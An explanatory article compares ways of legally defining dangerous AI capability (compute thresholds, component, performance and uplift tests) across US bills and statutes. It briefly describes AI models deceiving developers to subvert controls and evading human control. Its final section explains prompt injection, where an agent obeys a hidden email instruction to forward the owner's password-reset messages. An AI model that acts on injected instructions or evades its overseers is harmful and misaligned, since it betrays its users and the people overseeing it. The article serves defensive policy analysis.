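# Defining Dangerous AI Capability in Law: Counting Components or Measuring Uplift

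## What a definition of dangerous capability has to decide

In AI policy, a dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model or system that could contribute materially to severe harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control by deception. Most AI has no such ability. Laws and company policies that single out AI with dangerous capabilities need a test to identify it, and the people who write these rules disagree about what to test. Some would count what is present in the AI or went into making it, such as computing power, hazardous knowledge or tools. Others would measure what the AI does, especially how much more a person can do with it than without it.

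How dangerous a model's capability is depends on the user's resources as well as the model's skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a harmful outcome as a gate and a person's money, expertise, materials and access as a ladder toward it. AI can add rungs to the ladder. A model that explains uranium enrichment supplies no centrifuges, so it brings an ordinary user hardly any closer to a bomb, but the same explanation may give a state with a nuclear industry knowledge it lacked.

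### Why a rule needs a definition

People cannot enforce or obey a rule unless they can tell what it covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that when a definition is vague, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution, others do less and face unexpected punishment, and the public pays for the lawsuits. Recent US policy has this problem. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, notes that in August 2026 the administration reportedly finalized a framework for "covered frontier models" and declined to publish it. Outside developers therefore cannot check whether a planned model is covered. Two months earlier, *Trump's shadow AI policy*, from the news site Axios, described the government intervening company by company without clear rules,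 which created considerable uncertainty.

A definition can do four jobs. The most common is to decide who the law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, describes the usual method of choosing a quantity, setting a threshold value for it, and imposing heavier duties on anyone who exceeds that value.

A definition can also trigger safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treated a capability threshold as a level of ability that indicates higher risk and a need for stronger protections. A definition can justify halting a release, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses such go/no-go decisions. It can also help assign liability after harm, as California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have done by letting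 the attorney general seek damages from developers who failed to take reasonable care.

These jobs need answers at different times. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to know before they build a model whether regulation will apply to it, because some of the duties cover how it is built. The California Report likewise notes that a developer who learns only after release that a rule applies can hardly go back and govern its training data. Decisions about safeguards or release can wait until testers have examined the model. A court can decide later still, and will have evidence of what happened. One definition is therefore unlikely to suit all four jobs, and the California Report advises policymakers to match the threshold to the purpose of the rule.

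### Model, system or developer

A rule must also say what it classifies. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between models and systems blurred almost everywhere. Under its proposed definitions, a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how they turn inputs into outputs. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and whatever else the builder connects, such as tools, filters or a database.

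The line between model and system can affect what a rule covers and who answers for harm. Suppose a developer trains a model on a collection of hazardous virology papers. Under the definitions of Sun and colleagues, that knowledge belongs to the model. If the developer instead puts the same papers in a database that the AI searches while it runs, they belong to the system, and a rule about models alone would not cover them. Sun and colleagues also describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added at the system level had elicited the behavior.

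Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would base coverage on the developer, for instance on its yearly spending on AI research, rather than classify models or systems. They argue that capability no longer comes only from training, but also from scaffolding, the software that links models to tools and to one another, and from the computing power a system uses while it answers. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics.

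The California Report raises concerns about developer-level thresholds because a small company can build an influential and risky model, while a huge company may do only a little AI work. This objection applies most strongly to thresholds based on head count and revenue. It applies much less to thresholds based on AI research spending, though these would still miss a dangerous model that a small laboratory built cheaply. A developer's size may be a sensible reason to inspect it, but it doesn't help regulators decide which of its releases to stop.

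### The chain from inputs to risk

Whatever the rule classifies, its drafters must choose what to measure. The options form a chain: inputs, components, performance, uplift and risk. Inputs are the money, computing power and data that a developer puts into making the AI. A component is anything whose presence an inspector can check without observing the harmful task, such as the amount of computing power used in training, a type of data or knowledge, a tool, or a form of access. Performance is what the AI does when testers set it a task. Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with the AI than with a stated baseline of other people, tools and information. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm.

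Koessler and colleagues drew a shorter version of this chain, from training compute through capabilities to risk. They labeled the compute end "measurable" and the risk end "intrinsically relevant." They treat compute as a proxy (a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters) for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk.

Each link in the chain from computing power to harm only partly determines the next, so measuring an earlier link leaves more gaps between the measurement and the harm. Better algorithms let a developer get more ability from the same computing power, so the amount of computing power doesn't determine how well the AI performs. A high score shows that the AI can produce a good answer, but the person asking might have found the same answer in a library. Even large uplift causes no harm where nobody wants to misuse it or where society has prepared its defenses.

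The closer a measure is to actual harm, the harder it is to check. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts. They can measure performance only once they have a finished model and a good test, and measuring uplift also requires human participants. Estimating risk requires further assumptions about attackers and defenses, and Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that such estimates were still highly unreliable.

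The ordering is rough, however, because it depends on who does the checking, and "easy to check" often means easy for the developer. The California Report points out that outsiders may be able to repeat a performance evaluation, but confirming a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's machines, and outsiders may not be able to see the size of a training dataset.

Some authors would still base rules on the resulting harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives thresholds for misuse from expected harm, but for biological risk it lists experts' estimates of uplift at each stage as a key missing input. Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise, which is to decide how much risk is acceptable, work back to the capabilities that would push risk above that level, and then mostly test for those capabilities.

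### Three kinds of test

A component test is a definition that an AI meets when listed components are present, alone or together. The familiar example is the compute threshold, which applies a rule to any AI trained with more than a set number of operations. A co-location rule is stricter because an AI meets it only when several components are present in the same system. Neither test requires anyone to ask the AI a dangerous question.

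A performance test is a definition that an AI meets when it achieves a stated result on a task by itself. The task has to test for the specific danger, because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns, an AI with unusual training data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Testers observe only performance, so they will underrate an AI if they make too little effort to elicit its best results.

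An uplift test is a definition that an AI meets when measured uplift passes a stated level. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

If 10 percent of novices complete a task with ordinary resources and 50 percent complete it with the AI, the ratio U is 5. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference. If no one succeeds without the AI and someone succeeds with it, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

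They recommend that an experiment include at least three conditions: people working with the usual tools but without the AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. A performance test uses only the second condition. It measures more than a component test because testers watch the AI attempt a task and record the result. It still doesn't measure uplift, because testers compare that result with a pass mark rather than with what people achieve without the AI. An AI can therefore pass without adding to what people can already do, or fail even though a person working with it would have succeeded.

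Lawmakers who want an uplift test would have to define "uplift" themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organizations use the term in contradictory ways. A RAND paper used it for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute applied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants.

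### Two ways to be wrong

Any of these tests can be wrong in two ways. It can class a model as dangerous when it is not (a false positive), or it can miss a dangerous model (a false negative). Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that need no regulation, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that do.

| | The AI is dangerous | The AI is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
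| **Test positive** | True positive | False positive |
| **Test negative** | False negative | True negative |

Two rates summarize the table. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models (the left-hand column) that test positive, and specificity is the share of harmless models (the right-hand column) that test negative. A test that catches 8 of 10 dangerous models and clears 81 of 90 harmless ones has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. Regulators can always raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but a rule that covered every model would miss no dangerous models and have a specificity of zero. How much of one rate to give up for the other depends on how serious each kind of error is.

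Filling in the columns requires knowing which models are dangerous, and no register of such models exists. The proper standard is material contribution to severe harm, which people can usually only estimate. Using measured uplift as the standard instead would make the uplift test correct by definition, so comparing it with other tests would be unfair.

### Two invented systems

Suppose that a co-location rule covers any system that combines hazardous biological knowledge, laboratory software and internet access. System A has all three, so the rule covers it. Its answers are correct, but specialists already know them and beginners cannot act on them, so it helps nobody. System B has the knowledge and the software but no internet access, so the rule does not cover it, even though its patient instruction helps a novice a great deal.

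Testers give both systems a written exam on planning a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles the dangerous one, with a pass mark of 70 percent. System A scores 85 percent and System B scores 75 percent. The testers then recruit novices to carry out the procedure. Ten percent complete it with ordinary resources, 10 percent with System A, and 50 percent with System B. The uplift ratio is therefore 1 for System A and 5 for System B. The threshold for the uplift test is 5.

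| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| **Component test** | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| **Performance test** | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| **Uplift test** | Not dangerous | Dangerous |

The component test wrongly flags A as dangerous and misses B. B's lack of an internet connection didn't make it less dangerous, because the novice had a browser open. The performance test correctly flags B but also wrongly flags A, and with a pass mark of 80 it would have made both of the component test's mistakes. The uplift test classifies both systems correctly, but only because the example supplies a clean trial and a procedure that stands in perfectly for the dangerous one. An inspector could apply the component test in a day from the systems' documentation, whereas large studies with human participants can take months, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

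## How laws and bills word the test

American lawmakers have mostly put two definitions in the same law, one that is quick to apply and one that measures the danger itself. The first decides which developers and models the law covers, usually by counting the operations used in training. The second describes the harm the drafters fear, usually by comparing the AI's help with help from other sources. The threshold for training has settled at 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), but the comparison varies from bill to bill.

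### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the pattern for later laws and bills. It placed reporting duties on companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", a term it defined twice.

The order's main definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces, started with components: broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. It also required that the model "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The phrase about modification covered a model that failed a test but would pass after a little extra training. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model, so a tester would have had to judge what a determined user could get it to do.

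The order's first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is uplift language, because it compares the barrier with what it was before, and the barrier that matters is the one facing non-experts. One sentence of the order therefore contained a component test, a performance test and an example based on uplift.

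No company could apply that sentence to a model it had not yet trained. The order required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions. Until it did, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were primarily biological sequences such as DNA. *Legal Considerations* contrasts the subjective judgments in the main definition with these objective criteria, which a laboratory could look up.

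The two definitions covered different sets of models. The main definition would probably have missed a model trained mostly on genetic sequences, because such a model hardly has "broad" training data and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The placeholder applied to such a model at a thousandth of the general computing-power threshold. In effect, the drafters treated biological data as a component that made a smaller amount of computing power worrying.

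President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 10²⁶ figure remained in state law and in later bills. One of these, Senator Mitt Romney's proposed *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024), also required that a model have general-purpose ability or be designed for a hazardous field.

### SB 1047 and the word "without"

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

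This is an uplift test whose baseline was having no access to any covered model, rather than no access to the one under review. A developer therefore could not have escaped by showing that a competitor's covered model was just as helpful. The bill did not quantify "significantly" or say whose difficulty counted or how to measure it.

Computing power, not hazardous capability, determined which models the bill covered. A developer could then escape most of the duties if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. Later amendments replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" and moved the comparison into an exclusion for information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

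*Legal Considerations* describes how legislators also rewrote the coverage test. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or enough computing power that one could reasonably expect the model to match a 2024 model trained on that scale on common benchmarks. The final version removed the second criterion, kept the 10²⁶ figure, and added a requirement that the training cost more than $100 million.

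Two hypothetical models show the effect of the change. The first uses better algorithms to match a 2024 model that took 10²⁶ operations, but needs only 5 × 10²⁵ itself. The second uses 2 × 10²⁶ operations but costs only $60 million because chips have become cheap. The May version would have covered both models, and the final version would have covered neither. The May drafters widened the definition with an alternative criterion to avoid missing capable models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final drafters narrowed it with an additional criterion to avoid covering cheap ones.

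Even the May version's alternative fell short of a test of danger. It referred to general benchmarks, on which a model can do well without being useful to a weapon maker. It also depended on what one could reasonably expect of a model given its computing power, so it would not necessarily have required anyone to test the model.

Under the final text, the developer would have assessed its own training cost using average cloud prices. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost figure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

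### What California counts now

A year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Its text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. For example, a model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training run and another 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶.

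A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and adjusts it slightly does not become a "frontier developer", because the statute requires that the developer itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power. SB 1047 had handled this case with a separate threshold for fine-tuned models.

How much a covered developer must do then depends on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), amendments had raised this figure from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns. The same amendments removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

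### What California means by danger

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

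The statute's definitions do not explain "materially contribute", so courts would have to decide how large a contribution is material. On an ordinary reading, the model need not be the only cause of the harm, or even a necessary one. If an attacker could have hired a chemist but follows an AI's instructions instead, the AI has contributed materially to the attack, even though the attacker would have managed without it. The test concerns what the AI did in the incident rather than its uplift, which is the difference between the incident and what would have happened without the AI. A model can therefore satisfy this part of the definition with an uplift ratio of 1.

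"Expert-level assistance" sets a standard for the quality of the help but does not specify who receives it. It is closer to a performance test than to an uplift test, since the natural way to apply it is to ask specialists to grade the model's answers. Those graders might well have ranked the invented System A as more dangerous than System B, although only B helped novices.

The definition mentions cyberattacks only in the clause on conduct without meaningful human oversight, not in the assistance clause. Read literally, it covers a model that hacks a power grid on its own but not one that gives a team of human hackers the same ability while they direct each step. If that reading is correct, the omission is large, because an attack on a power grid is no less harmful when humans direct it.

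The statute sets a baseline by excluding from catastrophic risk any risk from a model's output if the public can already find the same information, in "substantially similar form", somewhere other than in a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to books, websites and other public material, but not to a rival's chatbot. However, the exclusion covers *information*, and an explanation that adapts published methods to a novice's particular mistakes may not exist anywhere in "substantially similar form", even if every fact in it does. Developers and regulators could argue about this for a long time, because the statute requires no measurement that would settle it.

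Another exclusion covers harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. California's drafters did not list dangerous combinations, such as a model with laboratory software, as a co-location rule would. The outcome depends on what the model contributed, so connecting it to a tool does not by itself make it dangerous in law or excuse it.

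The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on the compute count. It covers only risks from frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations cannot pose a catastrophic risk under the statute, whatever it helps people do. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models.

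### Where "dangerous capability" went

An earlier version of SB 53 defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. The Assembly committee lists the "collapsing" of that definition into "catastrophic risk" among the changes that narrowed the bill. The change matters because a catastrophic risk requires more proof than a capability. Testers can establish that a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen, but to establish a catastrophic risk they must also argue that mass casualties are foreseeable and that the model would contribute materially to them.

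The statute rarely requires anyone to make that argument to an official. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities "that could pose a catastrophic risk" and how it uses the results when deciding whether to deploy a model. According to the committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. California thus requires large developers to have a test for dangerous capability but lets them write it. One company may measure uplift with human participants while another relies on written questions, and both can comply.

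The law comes closest to judging a model by its observed behavior in its definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it, although the results of such evaluations are the usual evidence in a performance test. The exclusion is sensible for an incident-reporting rule, since otherwise developers would have to file a report each time an evaluation produced the deception it was testing for.

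### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California closely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with a federal draft, groups the three together. All three use the 10²⁶ count and define catastrophic risk in terms of death, serious injury or major property damage in a single incident. The differences it describes are mostly in enforcement. For example, New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days.

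The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote. By November 2026, the lawyer Jonathan Tam listed its annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, among the new state obligations in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether a model is dangerous. RAISE takes effect in January 2027.

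A separate Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk and forbids large frontier developers to use or deploy a model that would pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. The definition, which in California mainly shapes a company's disclosures, would then decide whether a release was lawful, so the vagueness of "materially contribute" would matter much more. The bill's findings also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, but its definition could not cover such a model if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

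### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposals borrow heavily from the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk dropped the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, which would have let many smaller harms count together toward the definition. The bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), restored the requirement.

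FRONTIER keeps California's 10²⁶ compute threshold and adds tiers based on revenue and spending. Over the previous 36 months, a "large" frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor this kind of developer-level measure, but the bill applies it only after the compute threshold is met. A company that spends $20 billion on AI without training a model above that threshold is not covered.

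The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk repeats most of California's wording, but its clause on weapons replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". California's test compares the AI's help with an expert's, while the federal test compares it with what the public can already get. An AI that recites a standard textbook flawlessly might meet California's test but would fail the federal one, and an AI that offers a crude but unpublished shortcut might do the reverse. The federal clause also adds cyber weapons, which covers much of the gap that California's definition leaves for attacks directed by human hackers.

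FRONTIER keeps the exclusion for public information, including the words that rule out other foundation models as a source, but its assistance clause has no such words. A developer could therefore argue that its model's help is "publicly available" because a competitor already sells access to a model that gives the same help. If courts accepted this, each release would raise the baseline for the next, and a model no more dangerous than those already on the market would never meet the test. SB 1047's original wording ruled out this argument, and adding a few words to FRONTIER would do the same.

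The bill gives a minor role to tools and access, which the count of operations ignores. Its definition of a "substantial modification" covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing the weights, enabling a new kind of fine-tuning or adding a feature, if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Here, adding a component leads to a new assessment but does not by itself class the model as dangerous.

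FRONTIER is more specific than the state laws about who assesses a model. Each very large developer would have to retain an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because this standard tests risk rather than inputs or uplift, a model could give attackers a great deal of uplift and still pass if its safeguards were strong and its benefits large. The evaluator would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an epidemic, but the bill provides no scale for comparing them.

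The Secretary of Commerce would make the most consequential judgment. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could restrict or suspend a frontier model after finding in writing that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. An evaluator who reached that conclusion would have 72 hours to refer the matter. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and could then go to court. An official might therefore be the first to define "not publicly available" precisely, under time pressure in an emergency.

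Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), her November 19 summary describes a version that would keep more protective state laws in force, whereas the July text would have displaced them. The article also reported that she had not released the full revised text by November 29. If the change stands, California's "expert-level" standard and the federal "not publicly available" standard could both apply to the same model.

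### Deciding case by case

The other recent proposals put more weight on who decides. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

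MONITOR would create a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model and independent verification organizations do the testing. When the evidence is unclear, the developer would have to wait until it satisfies the regulator, whereas under FRONTIER's emergency power the model stays on the market unless an official can show that it is dangerous.

The SAFE AI draft relies less on private evaluators. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this emergency power as covering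 models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and promises a law "built to adapt as the technology changes". An agency could write a compute count, a performance test or an uplift test into the standards and replace it later. Developers would eventually have a published rule, but most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

One provision of the draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development" of those models. California's governor has recommended a limit on inputs. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, reports that the state could cap the computing power a company uses to have AIs do AI research. The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendation.

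Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects mainly to the bill's procedures. Outside evaluators would assess models for catastrophic risk, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Two evaluators could then apply different tests under the same statute, and a developer could hire the more lenient one.

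To block a model under that draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

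Anthropic promised revisions in response to the criticism, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a different outline. Its proposals include government authority to block models deemed unsafe and mandatory safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

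### The instruments side by side

Six of the nine instruments in the table, all American, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide coverage, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US bills often rely on a high training threshold. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower compute threshold, 10²⁵, to create a presumption. The six American instruments describe the danger by comparison with the barriers non-experts already face, a world without covered models, or public information, but none specifies how much uplift is too much.

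| Instrument | What decides coverage | Performance or comparative wording | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** (2023, revoked) | Placeholder of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ with mainly biological sequence data | High performance on dangerous tasks, such as lowering barriers for non-experts | Commerce Department sets technical conditions |
| **SB 1047**, California (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ operations and, in the final version, a cost above $100 million | As introduced, harm "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model | Developer assesses its own model and costs |
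| **SB 53**, California (in force) | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | "Expert-level assistance", excluding public information | Developer, using thresholds it writes |
| **RAISE Act**, New York (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same as SB 53 | Developer |
| **SB 315**, Illinois (audits from 2028) | 10²⁶ operations | Largely the same as SB 53 | Developer, with outside audits of compliance |
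| **FRONTIER Act** (July 2026 text, not law) | 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Assistance "not publicly available"; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Licensed evaluators for the largest developers; Commerce Secretary in emergencies |
| **MONITOR Act** (not law) | Advanced models awaiting release | Evaluation before approval | Independent evaluators test; government approves |
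| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Frontier models, including those for internal use | Safety standards that the government sets | Government evaluators and Commerce Secretary |
| **Anthropic's draft** (leaked October 2026) | Frontier developers | Assessment for catastrophic risk | Self-certified evaluators; a federal court decides on blocking |

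## The case for counting components

The lawmakers who settled on 10²⁶ operations wanted a rule that a company could apply to itself before it built a model and that an official could check afterwards. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best measure available for that purpose, while conceding that it is only a crude proxy for risk. They argue that lawmakers need a cheap, early way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that the better measures of danger come too late.

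### What a count offers

A developer plans a large training run well in advance, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. The plan fixes the size of the model and the amount of data, which together give a close estimate of the operations required. The developer therefore knows before training starts whether the law will apply, and can tighten its security against theft before the model is finished.

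Outsiders can also check how much computing a developer used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁶. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Their invoices show roughly how much computing a customer bought without revealing the model's design or training data.

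Two auditors with the same records should reach nearly the same total, even though no official standard for the count exists. Heim and Koessler think the details of the method matter little, because the compute used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20 percent disagreement equals about seven weeks of growth, though it would still matter to a developer whose model is just below the threshold.

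Counting operations also avoids the risks of testing for dangerous capabilities. To find out whether an AI can help make a biological weapon, testers need rare expertise and sensitive information, and a successful test may produce the instructions that the law is meant to keep from attackers. A negative result may reflect poor elicitation, and a developer could even train a model to do badly on a known test. Neither problem can lower a model's operation count below a legal threshold.

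A threshold can also cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. According to *Legal Considerations*, American drafters chose 10²⁶ operations partly because the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10²⁵ or fewer, so any model above the threshold would be unfamiliar. US chemicals law works in a similar way. A manufacturer needs a license for any substance missing from a government list, even if nobody has shown that the substance is poisonous. This is probably the best defense of the number, but it will no longer hold once officials have studied many models above 10²⁶, because crossing the threshold will no longer mean that a model is unfamiliar.

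The burden of a compute threshold falls on companies that can afford it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10²⁵. They cite evidence that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, the larger run would cost $7 million after about seven years, and the threshold would begin to reach much smaller developers.

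Most of these advantages are specific to compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* warns that inspectors may struggle to verify how much biological data went into a model, and that drafters would have to say how much of a mixed dataset must be biological for it to count. Tools are easier to verify, because an inspector can read the list of those connected to a system in minutes, but a customer can connect another the same day.

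### All, any, or some

A rule that lists several components must also specify how many a system needs to meet the definition. It can require all of them, any one of them, or at least *m* of the *k* listed.

Suppose a rule lists three components, each present in 90 percent of dangerous systems and 20 percent of harmless ones. Suppose also that, within each group, having one component makes a system no more or less likely to have another. If the rule requires all three, it catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, of the dangerous systems. If it requires only one, it misses only the dangerous systems that lack all three, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, one in a thousand. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

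| Rule | Dangerous systems caught | Harmless systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **All three required** | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| **At least two of three** | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| **Any one sufficient** | 99.9% | 48.8% |

In real systems, the components tend to occur together, which would make the three rows more similar. Their order would stay the same, because every system with all three components also has at least two, and every system with at least two has at least one. A rule that requires fewer components therefore catches at least as many dangerous systems and flags at least as many harmless ones.

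The number of components a rule requires also affects how easily a developer can avoid it. If a rule covers systems with at least *m* of *k* listed components, a developer whose system has all *k* must remove *k* − *m* + 1 of them to escape it. With three on the list, that means removing one component if the rule requires all three, two if it requires two, and all three if any one is sufficient. Requiring more components to spare harmless systems therefore also makes the rule easier for developers of dangerous ones to avoid.

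The final version of California's SB 1047 required both of its criteria, while the placeholder in President Biden's order accepted either of two. The EU's AI Act is looser than both. *Legal Considerations* explains that the European Commission can designate a model even below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after considering seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality of the data, benchmark results and the number of users. Unlike an *m*-of-*k* rule, the Act does not specify how many of these criteria a model must meet. Officials weigh them as they see fit, so a developer whose model is below the threshold cannot work out in advance whether it will be designated.

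### Two rules for AI agents

Computer security offers the clearest case for treating components as dangerous in combination. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions in the material they read. An attacker can therefore hide a command in a web page or an email, and the agent may carry it out. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

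In his blog post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns users never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's email, obey its instruction to collect the owner's password-reset messages, and forward them. If any one is missing, the theft fails because the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data out. Requiring all three makes sense because they are the steps of the attack, whereas compute is only a statistical sign of danger.

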